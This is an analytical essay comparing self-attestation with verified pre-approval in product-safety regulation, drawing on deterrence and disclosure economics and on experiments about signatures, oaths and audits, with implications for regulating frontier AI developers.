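# Self-attestation compared with verified pre-approval: the evidence from other sectors and what it means for frontier AI

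## What a signed attestation is, and what approval adds

Under self-attestation, the company that makes a product concludes that it meets the applicable safety rule, says so in writing and starts selling. Under verified pre-approval, the company may not sell until someone else has examined evidence and agreed that the product meets the rule. The United States and the European Union each use both arrangements, for different goods. The choice has recently come up for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval process for their models patterned on aircraft certification.

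An American company that makes a household product for adults can usually certify the product itself, according to *General Use Products*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's guidance for manufacturers. The company tests each product or runs a "reasonable testing program", in its own laboratory or any other. It then writes a certificate stating that the product complies with the applicable rules, gives its retailers access to the certificate, and ships the product. The Commission does not review the certificate before the product ships. It also doesn't require a signature, because it treats issuing the certificate as enough. A false certificate can bring civil and possibly criminal penalties, so a "signed" attestation here means a statement that someone is accountable for, even if it carries no signature.

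A company that wants to sell a new kind of medical implant may need premarket approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's *PMA Review Process*, the company submits its laboratory and clinical studies, along with details of how it makes the device. The agency has 45 days to say whether the application is complete enough to review and 180 days to review it, with up to 180 more if the company adds significant new data. Officials may inspect the factory and audit the clinical data, and a first-of-a-kind device generally goes before an outside panel that meets in public. If the FDA approves the device, it publishes a summary of the evidence and attaches conditions, such as reporting adverse events. It can later withdraw the approval.

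### From notification to approval

Several arrangements lie between these two, and one lies below them both. Ordered by how much checking they involve, they look like this:

| Arrangement | What the regulator sees | When | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The product's existence and some basic details | Around the start of sales | The regulator must show that something is wrong |
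| Attestation | The maker's statement, sometimes only on request | At or after the start of sales | The regulator must show that the statement is false |
| Attestation with evidence on file | The statement, plus test reports and technical papers on request | Usually after sales begin | The maker must produce its evidence; the regulator must show that it falls short |
| Third-party certification | A private body's certificate or test results | The private body checks before sale; the regulator may look later | The maker must satisfy the private body |
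| Government approval | The evidence itself | Before sale | The applicant must convince the regulator |

American cosmetics are an example of notification without approval. The FDA's *Registration & Listing of Cosmetic Product Facilities and Products* counts 1,298,361 active product listings from 16,398 facilities, and the agency warns that a listing number does not indicate approval. (Makers of dietary supplements likewise notify the FDA of certain claims.) The register is still useful because officials can see what is on the market. More checking does not always give them more information. Makers of general household goods, who face the next level of checking, have traditionally had no duty to file their certificates with the government, so officials could know less about that market than about cosmetics. The CPSC has narrowed the gap by requiring importers of most regulated products to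 file certificates electronically from 8 July 2026.

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, follows the international standard in defining an attestation as any statement, issued after a review, that a product has met its requirements. This includes an independent certifier's certificate. Debates about self-attestation concern the narrower case that the standard calls a supplier's declaration of conformity: the maker's own statement, accepted without a prior check. Examples include the declarations that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) accepts for some electronic equipment and the statement Texas takes from operators of driverless vehicles. Cryptographic "attestation", in which a computer proves what hardware or software it is running, is a different concept.

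Carnahan and Phelps write that regulators generally accept a maker's declaration when the consequences of a bad product are low, when suitable penalties exist, "and/or" when there are ways to get bad products off the market. Read loosely, the "and/or" would allow a declaration for a quite dangerous product so long as the fines were high. But fines deter only companies that can pay them and expect to be caught.

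An attestation is easier to check when the maker has to keep its evidence on file. The European Union's *CE marking* guidance, which covers products from toys to machinery, tells makers that no central EU body gives permission to use the mark. However, the maker must keep its declaration and technical documentation for at least ten years and give them to a national authority on request. A maker without these documents has therefore broken the rules, even if no one has shown that its product is dangerous. The American certificate gives an inspector less to check. The CPSC has never set general requirements for what makes a testing program "reasonable", and its staff recommend a written program but don't require one in every case. An inspector can test whether the product meets the safety rule, but whether the maker had good grounds for certifying that it did is open to argument.

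The United States has stricter requirements for children's products. CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance* requires a test by one of the more than 600 laboratories worldwide that the Commission has accepted. The company then issues the certificate itself, so the certificate is still the maker's own statement, supported by an outside test. For higher-risk products such as medical devices, EU law can require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state.

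Regulators like private checkers partly because they save staff. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014), a study of eight US federal programs, gives figures for FCC equipment authorisations. Applications rose from 3,168 in 2000 to 13,645 in 2011, while the number the agency processed itself fell from 2,645 to 218. Private certifiers handled the rest, and the FCC's own team stayed at roughly seven to ten people. But the checker works for the regulator while being paid by the company it checks, and McAllister cites research on financial auditing that finds many reasons for bias in that position. Price competition also tempts checkers to be less thorough. One observer of garment-factory audits in Asia saw short visits with too little interviewing and inspection.

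*Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product without a regulator's explicit approval, given on the basis of experiments on that product. The word "explicit" matters because under the American drug law of 1938, companies had to submit evidence of safety but could sell a drug if the FDA did not refuse it within 60 days. Amendments in 1962 lengthened the period to 180 days and introduced clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety. Anyone designing an approval rule has to decide what happens if the regulator does not respond in time, since that determines who bears the consequences when the regulator is overworked.

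### Who checks, and when

Who checks a product (the maker, a third party it pays, or the state) is a separate question from whether the check comes before or after sale, though people who argue about attestation and approval often confuse the two. A government can audit a maker's statement rigorously after sale, while an approval before sale can rest almost entirely on the maker's own tests.

Greenhouse gas reporting in the United States is an example of the former. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered making industrial facilities hire outside verifiers for their emissions figures, but decided against it. McAllister reports that facilities submit their own figures, and the EPA runs automated checks, asks follow-up questions and audits sites where necessary. The agency thought outside verification might have delayed the data by three to six months, and it would still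 have had to check the figures for consistency itself. No product is waiting for permission in this case, but the design carries over. The government takes the company's word at the start and puts its effort into testing it later.

Drug approval is the reverse. The FDA's *Development & Approval Process* page says that its drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", apart from some limited research. The company runs the trials, generally two well-designed ones, and submits the results. A team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and other scientists then reviews them, aiming to act within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Approval adds expert reviewers who can ask for more information, and it keeps the product off the market during the review. It does not by itself add an independent measurement. If the company has faked its data, the reviewers may well be misled, which is one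 reason the FDA audits clinical data for medical devices and can deny approval over a false statement of material fact.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation, which measures what a model does, from verification, which checks whether claims about the model hold and includes attestation, certification and audit. In its sample, which excludes the United States and China, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Asking developers in these non-EU jurisdictions for a signed attestation would mean asking them to vouch for tests that no law requires them to run.

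Checking a product before sale rather than after matters most when harm comes fast. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company's control laboratory cleared a liquid sulfanilamide medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 crates. Nobody tested it for toxicity until about a month later, after doctors had reported deaths. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison. The FDA put nearly all its inspectors and chemists onto recovering the medicine, but more than 100 people still died, as *Certified Safe* recounts. The case for holding back sale until approval is weaker where harm is slow and a recall can reach the product.

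In *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) advise agencies to decide how independent the checker must be by weighing the risk and consequences of a bad product against the time and money needed to show that a product is good. They suggest asking about the industry's record, whether liability and penalties are effective deterrents, and how likely a recall is. They acknowledge that the result is an estimate and that no formula produces it. For a new technology, the question about the industry's record may have no useful answer.

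### What counts as a good result

Four results matter in comparing these regimes. The most obvious is whether the signed statements are true. An untrue statement is a false attestation whether the signer lied, was careless or did not know, because the buyer gets the same product in each case.

Whether an attestation is true is a separate question from how much harm the product causes. In their primer, Carnahan and Phelps imagine a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but not the heating element. A maker could honestly declare that its pot meets this standard, and the pot could still start a fire. A harmless product can also have a false attestation.

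Approval also adds delay and cost for both the regulator and the company. A checker can mistakenly approve a bad product, or mistakenly reject or delay a good one. Attestation avoids the queue and most of the mistaken rejections and delays, but it lets more bad products through at the start.

The last result is the information and legal liability a regime creates. Officials can use a register to see what is on sale. A certificate identifies who vouched for a product, and a false one may itself be an offence, so prosecutors can act before anyone is injured. McAllister's criteria for third-party programs overlap with these results. She considers the reliability of the checks, rates of compliance and the agency's capacity, and adds acceptance by industry and the public. Acceptance helps a program survive, but people can accept a program whose checks catch very little.

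### What each kind of evidence can show

Audits are the most direct evidence of whether statements are true, but the results depend heavily on how the auditor picks the cases. A random sample can be used to estimate the share of all statements that are false. If a regulator draws 200 statements at random from 10,000 and finds 20 false, the best estimate of that share, p, is 10 percent. The usual margin of error is about twice the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the sample size, which gives a range of roughly 6 to 14 percent. Even if none of the 200 were false, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5 percent.

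Now suppose the regulator runs a targeted audit, checking 200 statements that drew complaints, and finds that 120 are false. We can infer almost nothing about the other 9,800 from this 60 percent failure rate. The share of false statements among all 10,000 could be anywhere from 1.2 to 99.2 percent. Targeted audits are a sensible way to catch offenders, and they prove that a kind of violation exists. They cannot show how common it is, though press reports quote their failure rates as if they could. To run a random audit, the regulator needs a list to draw from, or at least a fair way to sample the shops. This is a practical argument for making companies file their statements.

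Neither sort of audit measures harm unless the auditor tests the product as well as checking the paperwork. Observing products in use comes closer, provided someone also records how much they were used, because ten injuries in a thousand hours is a much higher rate than ten in a million. Observation works less well for rare disasters, because a dangerous product that fails once a decade would probably go a few years without an accident, as a safe one would.

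The most useful evidence on what a prior check changes comes from comparing the same product with and without one, across countries or before and after a change in the law. Such comparisons can measure both harm and delay, but places with different approval rules usually differ in other ways, such as in their courts or in how strictly they police goods already on sale. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the treatment at random, for instance by having some people sign a form at the top and others at the bottom, but a volunteer with a few dollars at stake is a poor stand-in for a company with a product to launch. Theory can work out when signing honestly is in the signer's interest, but not the actual chance of getting caught.

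Finally, case reports show how a regime fails and what records and liability remain afterward. They over-represent wrong approvals, which produce identifiable victims and often an inquiry. Wrong refusals are rarely written up, because the people affected never knew about the product they went without.

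## What economic theory predicts

Economists treat a false attestation like any other offence: a company commits it when it expects to come out ahead. The idea goes back to an economist, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, whose essay first appeared in 1968. A person breaks the law, in Becker's account, if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring in some other activity. For a company that cares only about its average winnings and losses (a "risk-neutral" company), signing falsely pays when

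g > p × f

where g is the gain from the false statement, p is the chance that the regulator catches and punishes it, and f is the penalty.

### When signing falsely pays

Suppose a company can save $2 million by skipping its safety tests and signing the attestation anyway. The regulator catches one false statement in twenty and fines the signer $10 million. The expected penalty is 5 percent of $10 million, or $500,000, so the company signs. The regulator could deter it by raising the fine above $40 million, or by keeping the fine at $10 million and catching more than one in five.

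A risk-neutral company would respond equally to a proportional increase in either its chance of being caught or the fine. Catching more offenders requires inspectors, laboratories and lawyers, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money from the company to the government. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few enormously. This makes attestation look very attractive, since a regulator could accept nearly every statement unread and still keep companies honest.

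Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, in which offending usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. The pattern may not carry over from individual criminals to companies, but it is a reason to be wary of relying on large fines that regulators rarely impose.

The policy also fails if the company can't pay the fine. A company worth $15 million loses no more from a $40 million fine than from a $15 million one. At a 5 percent chance of getting caught, its expected loss is at most $750,000, well below the $2 million it saves. No fine will deter it at that detection rate, so the regulator would have to catch more than 13 percent of false statements. Legal caps on penalties, such as those in some AI laws, have the same effect on a rich company.

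Delay also weakens the penalty. Suppose a richer company faces the $40 million fine, but its false statement comes to light only when people fall ill ten years later. If the company discounts future money at 8 percent a year, that fine is equivalent to about $18.5 million today, and the expected penalty drops from $2 million to roughly $930,000. The fine would have to exceed $86 million to offset the delay. By then the executives who signed may have left, or the company may have closed. Testing products soon after they go on sale raises the chance of catching a false statement and shortens the delay before the penalty.

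The same calculation applies to carelessness. A company that never tests its product is weighing the cost of testing against the penalty for a false statement. If the law punishes only deliberate lies, the company can save money by not finding out whether its statement is true.

Becker's equation for the number of offences includes a catch-all term for other influences, such as a person's willingness to do something illegal, so the theory doesn't imply that every company lies whenever it would profit from lying. Any effect a signature has apart from creating liability would have to work through this catch-all term.

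### Liability after harm, or rules before it

Lawsuits are another source of penalties. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether society should rely on them or regulate behaviour in advance. Liability works better when companies know more about their own risks than officials do, but regulation is preferable when companies could not pay in full for the harm they cause or might escape being sued. Administrative costs tend to favour liability, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check every company, including the careful ones.

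A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns these factors into a model. Each party spends money on care, which lowers the chance of an accident. The parties differ in how much harm an accident would do, and each knows how much harm its own would do. The regulator knows only how harm is distributed across parties, so it must set a single standard based on the average. Parties whose accidents would do less harm than average then spend too much on care, and those whose accidents would do more spend too little. Under liability, parties spend more on care when the potential harm is greater, but they still spend too little if they might escape suit or if the harm would exceed their assets.

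Shavell works through an example in which an accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator relies on a standard alone, the best one requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. Which method works better depends on what parties own and how likely victims are to sue:

| Party's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better method if used alone | Best standard if liability also applies |
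|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

Someone with $60,000 who would cause $100,000 of harm expects to pay only $30,000 after an accident, which is too little to motivate proper care. In the other two cases, the best policy combines regulation with liability. The regulator sets a lower standard than it otherwise would, and the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier parties to exceed it. Much existing law is similar, in that meeting a safety rule generally does not protect a company from being sued.

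Attestation has features of both regulation and liability. Shavell's regulated parties must meet the standard before they may start, whereas a company that attests has only to say that it does. Its incentive to tell the truth comes from later penalties, so attestation, like liability, deters poorly when a company has few assets or is unlikely to be caught. But attestation has one advantage over an ordinary lawsuit, because a regulator that can punish the false statement itself doesn't have to trace a harm, such as a cancer, to a particular factory.

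Shavell later argued, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2011), that courts should examine conduct in more detail than a regulator would because they examine it only after harm. Waiting until harm occurs saves enforcement costs for falling trees and traffic accidents, but the saving is worth much less where a single accident could be a catastrophe.

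### Why good companies might reveal themselves

The arguments so far have relied on a penalty. In a more optimistic theory, buyers' suspicion forces companies to tell the truth even when nobody orders them to disclose anything. Grossman (1981) illustrated it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* with a seller of apples. A closed box could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may print it on the label, print something vaguer such as "at least six", or print nothing, but can't lie.

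A buyer who sees "at least six" on a box of apples should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with a blank label is empty.

The process is easier to follow with ten companies whose products are worth $1, $2 and so on up to $10:

1. If all ten stay silent, buyers can't tell them apart and pay the average, $5.50. The companies whose products are worth $6 or more gain by proving it.
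2. Buyers now know that a silent company's product is worth between $1 and $5, and they pay $3. The $4 and $5 companies speak up.
3. The average among the rest falls to $2, so the $3 company speaks up.
4. The average falls to $1.50, and the $2 company speaks up too. Only the worst company has nothing to gain from disclosure, and its silence now identifies it.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in a model where a salesman chooses which facts to show a customer. The customer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for treating anything withheld as bad news, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

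If real markets worked this way, regulators would only need to punish lies, because buyers would treat a seller's silence with suspicion. But both papers depend on strong assumptions. In Grossman's paper, buyers can verify any statement after the sale at no cost. In Milgrom's, they can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know", so the salesman cannot hide the existence of a bad test.

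Without verification, the process never starts. All ten companies can claim that their product is worth $10, including the one selling the $1 product. Buyers learn nothing from this claim, so they go back to paying an average price. Companies with good products may then leave the market because this price doesn't cover their costs. Economists call this the "lemons" problem, after the American slang for a bad used car. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, a statement too vague for any patient to check.

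Mandatory attestation can make matters worse in one respect, because others can no longer infer anything from a company's silence. If every company has to sign to enter the market, an honest signature and a false one look the same. The signature separates good products from bad only if companies with bad products would lose more than they gain by signing falsely, which is Becker's condition again.

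Sellers can offer a warranty instead of a statement that nobody can check. Buyers may find it hard to judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down. A company that knows its cars are reliable can cheaply promise to pay for breakdowns, and Grossman shows that buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A warranty is of little use, though, if the harm falls on bystanders or bankrupts the company.

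Limited attention causes a different problem. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the customer can absorb only a few of the salesman's many facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The customer can still assume that the omitted facts are no better than the worst one reported, but can't tell how much worse they are. Similarly, someone reading a safety summary that lists five passed tests can't tell how much was left out if they don't know how many tests the company ran.

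Grossman doubted that forcing companies to disclose more would always help, because a company that fears lawsuits under a broad disclosure law may give buyers too much irrelevant detail. He also said that his result fails when disclosure is costly, and told readers to treat his policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

### Approval when nobody knows the truth

A regulator that must approve a product before sale faces a different problem from a buyer reading a label, because the company often doesn't know how safe its product is either. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) model this uncertainty in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*. The company has a better estimate than the regulator, but neither ever learns the true quality. The company can run up to two experiments, with results visible to both, and then submit the product or withdraw it. If it submits,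 the regulator approves or refuses the product.

The company estimates its product's quality as the share of trials that succeed, and updates the estimate after each one. Suppose its prior knowledge is equivalent to ten trials with four successes, so it expects a quality of 0.40, while the regulator requires 0.41. If the next trial succeeds, the estimate rises to 5/11, or about 0.45, and the product meets the requirement. If it fails, the estimate drops to 4/11, or about 0.36. Without the regulator's veto, the company would have less reason to pay for the trial.

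Because trials involve luck, a regulator will sometimes approve bad products and refuse good ones. If good products pass a trial 80 percent of the time and bad ones 30 percent, a regulator that requires a pass in a single trial wrongly refuses 20 percent of good products and wrongly approves 30 percent of bad ones. Requiring two passes out of two cuts wrong approvals to 9 percent but raises wrong refusals to 36 percent. Requiring at least six passes in ten trials brings both error rates below 5 percent, but every decision then has to wait for ten trials.

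Officials may give wrong approvals more weight than wrong refusals because wrong approvals are much more visible. A public regulator therefore has reason to be too strict.

Carpenter and colleagues also claim that approval can increase the use of products even if it barely improves their safety. The required experiments and the refusals of approval leave buyers less uncertain about the products that remain. In the model, buyers are then more likely to enter the market and, once in it, to switch to a better product. This contradicts the usual expectation that barriers to entry reduce consumption.

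The model's results depend heavily on the assumptions that experiments are unbiased, that the regulator can see them, and that the company cannot predict their results. A company that runs many trials and submits only the best ones violates these assumptions. Buyers would then become more confident without good reason and use more of a product that might hurt them. The model also omits many of the costs of approval, and its authors say it is not by itself an argument for creating a new FDA.

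The model bears on a disagreement about what frontier AI developers' superior knowledge of their own systems implies for regulation. In Shavell's framework, that knowledge favours liability. *Certified Safe* argues that it favours approval, because approval would narrow the knowledge gap. Either view can be right, depending on whether officials could design experiments that reveal what developers know, and *Certified Safe* lists creating reliable experiments among the main unsolved challenges.

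### The checker's own incentives

When a private certifier does the checking, Becker's condition applies to the certifier instead of the company. Suppose a company pays a certifier $100,000 a year and will switch to another if its product is refused. If the certifier expects four more years of fees, approving a bad product is worth $400,000 to it. If there is a 3 percent chance that the product's failure will be traced back to the certificate, and the certifier would then lose $5 million in damages and future business, the expected penalty is $150,000, which is less than the fees it would keep by being lenient.

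The certifier can be lenient without taking a bribe or even thinking of itself as dishonest, for example by accepting the company's explanation of an odd result or rounding a measurement down. Concern for its reputation may hold it back if buyers value a strict certificate. But a company that needs the certificate only to satisfy the law has no reason to pay extra for strictness.

A regulator can discourage leniency in two ways. It can recheck some of the certifier's work, which in this example deters leniency once the chance of exposure passes 8 percent. Or it can choose the certifier and pay it from a common fund, so that the certifier no longer loses a client by refusing approval. An experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tried changes of both kinds.

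### Where the better regime switches

These pieces fit into a single comparison. Let b be the share of products that are bad and H the harm a bad product does before someone discovers it and takes it off the market. If the regulator accepts attestations, the expected loss per product is

b × H

Approval prevents part of that harm but adds costs of its own. Let D be the cost of review and delay for each application, e the share of bad products that the checker wrongly approves, r the share of good products that it wrongly refuses, and V the value lost with each refused good product. The expected loss per product is then

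D + (b × e × H) + ((1 − b) × r × V)

Suppose that 5 percent of products are bad, review and delay cost $500,000 per application, and the checker misses 20 percent of bad products. It also refuses 2 percent of good ones, each worth $10 million. The result depends on the harm:

| Harm from a bad product before discovery | Expected loss under attestation | Expected loss under approval |
|---|---|---|
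| $10 million | $0.50 million | $0.79 million |
| $17.25 million | $0.86 million | $0.86 million |
| $50 million | $2.50 million | $1.19 million |

Attestation is better when the harm from a bad product is below $17.25 million, and approval is better above that. This threshold is sensitive to how many bad products the certifier misses. At a harm of $20 million, the loss is $0.89 million under approval and $1.00 million under attestation, but approval is better only if the certifier misses fewer than 31 percent of bad products. If a lenient certifier misses half of them, the loss under approval rises to $1.19 million, and attestation is better.

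Better policing after sale can also reverse the result. Suppose regular testing costs $100,000 per product and finds bad products twice as quickly, which cuts the harm from $20 million to $10 million. Attestation then costs $0.60 million per product, including testing, which is well below the cost of approval. The difference grows if the threat of testing also keeps some bad products off the market.

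Rare disasters, by contrast, strengthen the case for approval. If one bad product in a thousand caused a $50 billion disaster, the average harm from a bad product would rise by $50 million, to $70 million. The expected loss would be $3.5 million under attestation and $1.39 million under approval. Nearly all of this difference comes from an event that a regulator might never have observed, so the choice of regime for such products depends on an estimate of how likely that event is.

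### Predictions that data can test

If Becker's condition describes companies, random audits should find many false statements wherever regulators seldom check, even if the maximum fine is large. False statements should be more common among sellers with few assets, or with assets beyond the regulator's reach. Changing the form that people sign, without changing the chance of a check, should not affect how often they make false statements. If it does, something other than fear of punishment is influencing what they report.

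The disclosure theory implies that self-reported results will be close to the truth where buyers can measure them cheaply. Where buyers can't, it implies that most companies will report a pass and that outside measurements will be worse than the companies' own. A missing report should indicate poor results only where reporting is voluntary.

When companies choose and pay their own checkers, theory predicts that the checkers will report suspiciously many results just inside the legal limit. Independent retests of the same products or factories should find more failures than the original checks did, and this difference should shrink when someone else picks and pays the checker.

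Approval should reduce the number of bad products on sale and delay the arrival of good ones. Its effect on use is harder to predict. If approval works mainly as a barrier, people should use a product less after a government starts requiring it. If approval makes people more confident in products, as Carpenter and colleagues argue, use should hold steady or even rise, though a researcher would have to rule out better products as the cause.

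## Experiments on signatures, audits and inspections

Where people sign a form, or whether they sign it at all, should affect their honesty only if something besides fear of punishment keeps them honest. Researchers can test this by randomly varying one part of an arrangement at a time, and they have done so for the signature, the chance of a check and the way a checker gets paid. The results can show which parts of a regime change what people report, but they can't rank self-attestation against pre-approval, because none of the experiments required approval for some products while accepting attestations for others.

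### Moving the signature

The best-known experiments on signatures turned out to rest partly on fabricated data. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) proposed that people who lie on a form have already done so, and found excuses for it, when they sign at the end. Signing first was supposed to make them think about honesty before they were tempted.

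In the first experiment, 101 students and university employees had five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles and were paid $1 for each one they later claimed to have solved. They reported their earnings and travel costs on a mock tax form, which they signed at the top, at the bottom or not at all. Hidden codes let the researchers match each form to a worksheet and see who had overclaimed. The paper reports that 37 percent of people who signed at the top overclaimed, compared with 79 percent of those who signed at the bottom and 64 percent of those who didn't sign. For a second laboratory experiment, with 60 people, it reports 37 percent among those who signed at the top and 63 percent among those who signed at the bottom.

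The third experiment used 13,488 forms on which customers of an American car insurer reported their odometer readings. Customers had a reason to understate their mileage, because driving less meant lower premiums. Those who signed at the top of the form supposedly reported about 2,400 more miles per car than those who signed at the bottom, a difference of 10 percent.

Companies normally sign an attestation after filling in everything else. Even on the paper's own figures, signing at the bottom was no better than not signing, so the paper gave little support to attestations as regulators usually design them. It was appealing because its remedy, signing at the top, looked almost free. Governments around the world tried to apply it, and one local government spent six months and $15,000 of staff time on moving a signature box, according to Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing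 at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*.

Kristal's team, which included all five original authors, ran six new studies with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing first. The largest, with 2,522 online workers, found an effect on reported performance of 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error that ruled out effects much larger than 0.09 in either direction. Another study repeated the original puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, without the group that didn't sign. The effect on puzzle claims was 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, compared with the roughly one standard deviation reported in 2012. Signing first had room to reduce dishonesty, since 56 percent of the comparison group cheated.

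Kristal and colleagues also found a difference in the insurance data that predated the experiment. The cars of customers who would later sign at the bottom had already been driven about 15,000 more miles, on average, than the other group's cars. Random assignment of more than 13,000 forms should have produced nearly equal averages, so the team suspected that the insurer had not assigned the forms at random. They posted the data online.

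In 2021, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, who write the blog Data Colada, concluded that someone had fabricated the mileage data in the insurer's file. They published their analysis with a group of anonymous researchers who had found most of the evidence. Most drivers normally cover a moderate distance, and a few cover very little or a great deal. In the file, customers were as likely to have driven 1,000 miles as 40,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. People also tend to round the mileages they write down, as these customers had in their earlier reports, but the new readings showed no rounding. A random number generator would produce both patterns. The bloggers could not tell from the file alone who had fabricated the data. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, as one of its authors, Nina Mazar, notes on Many Co-Authors' *Living #100* page.

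The first laboratory experiment is also disputed. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), a later post on the same blog, uses traces left in the spreadsheet to argue that someone moved participants between groups by hand. Eight suspicious rows showed an extreme effect in the predicted direction. Francesca Gino, the author who the bloggers believe handled the data, denies the charge in *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper* and says that a Harvard report that reached much the same conclusion is also wrong. Her lawsuit against Harvard was still under way in July 2026, according to Data Colada's *Fake data* archive, with any trial scheduled for December.

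The retraction removes the evidence for signing first, and the replications give a separate reason to expect no benefit from it. The case also shows why it helps to keep evidence on file. The paper's claim of a large effect was public from 2012, but outsiders found the fabrication only once they had the raw data. The EU requires makers to keep technical documentation, which similarly lets inspectors check the evidence behind a claim.

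### Swearing to tell the truth

The replications compared two places to sign, so they leave open whether signing is better than not signing, and Kristal and colleagues explicitly make no claim about that. One of their six studies did include a group that signed nothing. In that study, 444 participants rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total, with higher totals earning more lottery tickets. Every group overstated its rolls slightly, by similar amounts whether or not people signed.

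Field experiments on adding a signature have had mixed results. Kristal and colleagues cite one in Guatemala that showed taxpayers an extra signature prompt in a pop-up window before they filled in their form. The prompt made no difference, though everyone still signed at the end. Kristal and colleagues also cite an American trial in which a new signature prompt at the start of a form raised the median sales that vendors declared to the government. That trial is the closest to a company's attestation because sellers filled in the form, but its report gave no further statistics.

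A solemn oath did reduce lying in a French experiment. In *Truth-telling under Oath* (2019), Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues used a two-player game. A computer rolls a die and shows the result only to the "sender", who then reports it to the "receiver", truthfully or not. The receiver picks a number, and both players' pay depends on whether it matches the roll. Only the sender knows what each outcome pays. In some rounds a successful lie benefits the sender at the receiver's expense, and in others it benefits both.

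Before half of the sessions, a staff member invited each sender, alone, to sign a form headed "Solemn Oath", promising on their honour to tell the truth throughout the experiment. Senders could refuse, and signing did not affect their pay. In the first experiment, 115 of 120 signed. The researchers also varied the instructions, which either described the choice neutrally, as sending a message, or called a false message a lie.

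The first experiment had 240 senders, who each made four choices. In a second one, 224 senders each made a single choice, which always counted towards their pay.

| Experiment | Instructions | Lies without an oath | Lies with an oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four choices each | Neutral | 34.2% | 30.4% |
| Four choices each | Call a lie a lie | 25.4% | 17.1% |
| One choice each | Neutral | 43.9% | 27.3% |
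| One choice each | Call a lie a lie | 33.3% | 12.7% |

The small drop in the first row could easily be due to chance. The drop in the second row is statistically significant, and the number of senders who never lied rose from 14 of 60 to 32 of 60. When senders made only one choice each, the oath reduced lying under both sets of instructions, but more strongly when the instructions named the lie. Nobody faced a penalty for breaking the oath, so this effect belongs in Becker's catch-all term.

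The oath may have done so little in the first row because senders didn't think of a false message as a lie, or because they did but thought the game allowed it. Jacquemet and colleagues favour the second explanation because liars who had taken the oath under neutral instructions hesitated longer, with a median of 37 seconds against 31 for liars who hadn't. They infer that the oath made lying harder for these people. This reading assumes that slower decisions reflect a moral struggle, which is plausible but hard to prove.

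If the same is true of product rules, the wording of an attestation matters more than the position of the signature. Signers have much more room to think of a statement as true when it says the company has a "reasonable testing program" than when it says the company ran a named test on a named date and the product passed. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of wording, though doing so would be cheap.

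Oaths can also affect the people who rely on them. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (2015), Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues had all players sign a truth-telling oath before a game that rewarded coordination and let them exchange messages. Coordination rose by nearly 50 percent, and players sent more truthful messages and trusted the ones they received more. The extra trust is useful only if honesty also rises, as it did here.

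A regulator's form may well have a weaker effect than the oath did. Senders earned only about €11 or €12 on average, including a €5 fee for turning up, and took the oath shortly before the game. The researchers theorize that people feel bound by a promise they make freely. A company that has to sign before it can sell is not promising freely, and an executive who signs dozens of such forms a year may barely notice one more.

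### Raising the chance of a check

Tax returns resemble attestations in that the taxpayer states a figure and the authority usually accepts it. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. Officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and audited none of the other half. The following year, the researchers randomly assigned letters threatening an audit to people in both halves.

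Because officials chose the cases at random, their audits could measure how common evasion was. Even a thorough audit misses some well-hidden income, so the measured rate is best read as a minimum.

The auditors found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, and almost none on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported to the authority. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on the rest, where there was little evasion to deter.

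This fits the deterrence condition well. Suppose a taxpayer would gain $1,000 by leaving out some income. If the tax authority has a 5 percent chance of noticing, the penalty has to exceed $20,000 to make the omission unprofitable. If an employer has already reported the same income, raising the chance to 95 percent, a penalty of about $1,053 is enough. A second source of information can therefore deter omissions that would otherwise require a penalty few people could pay.

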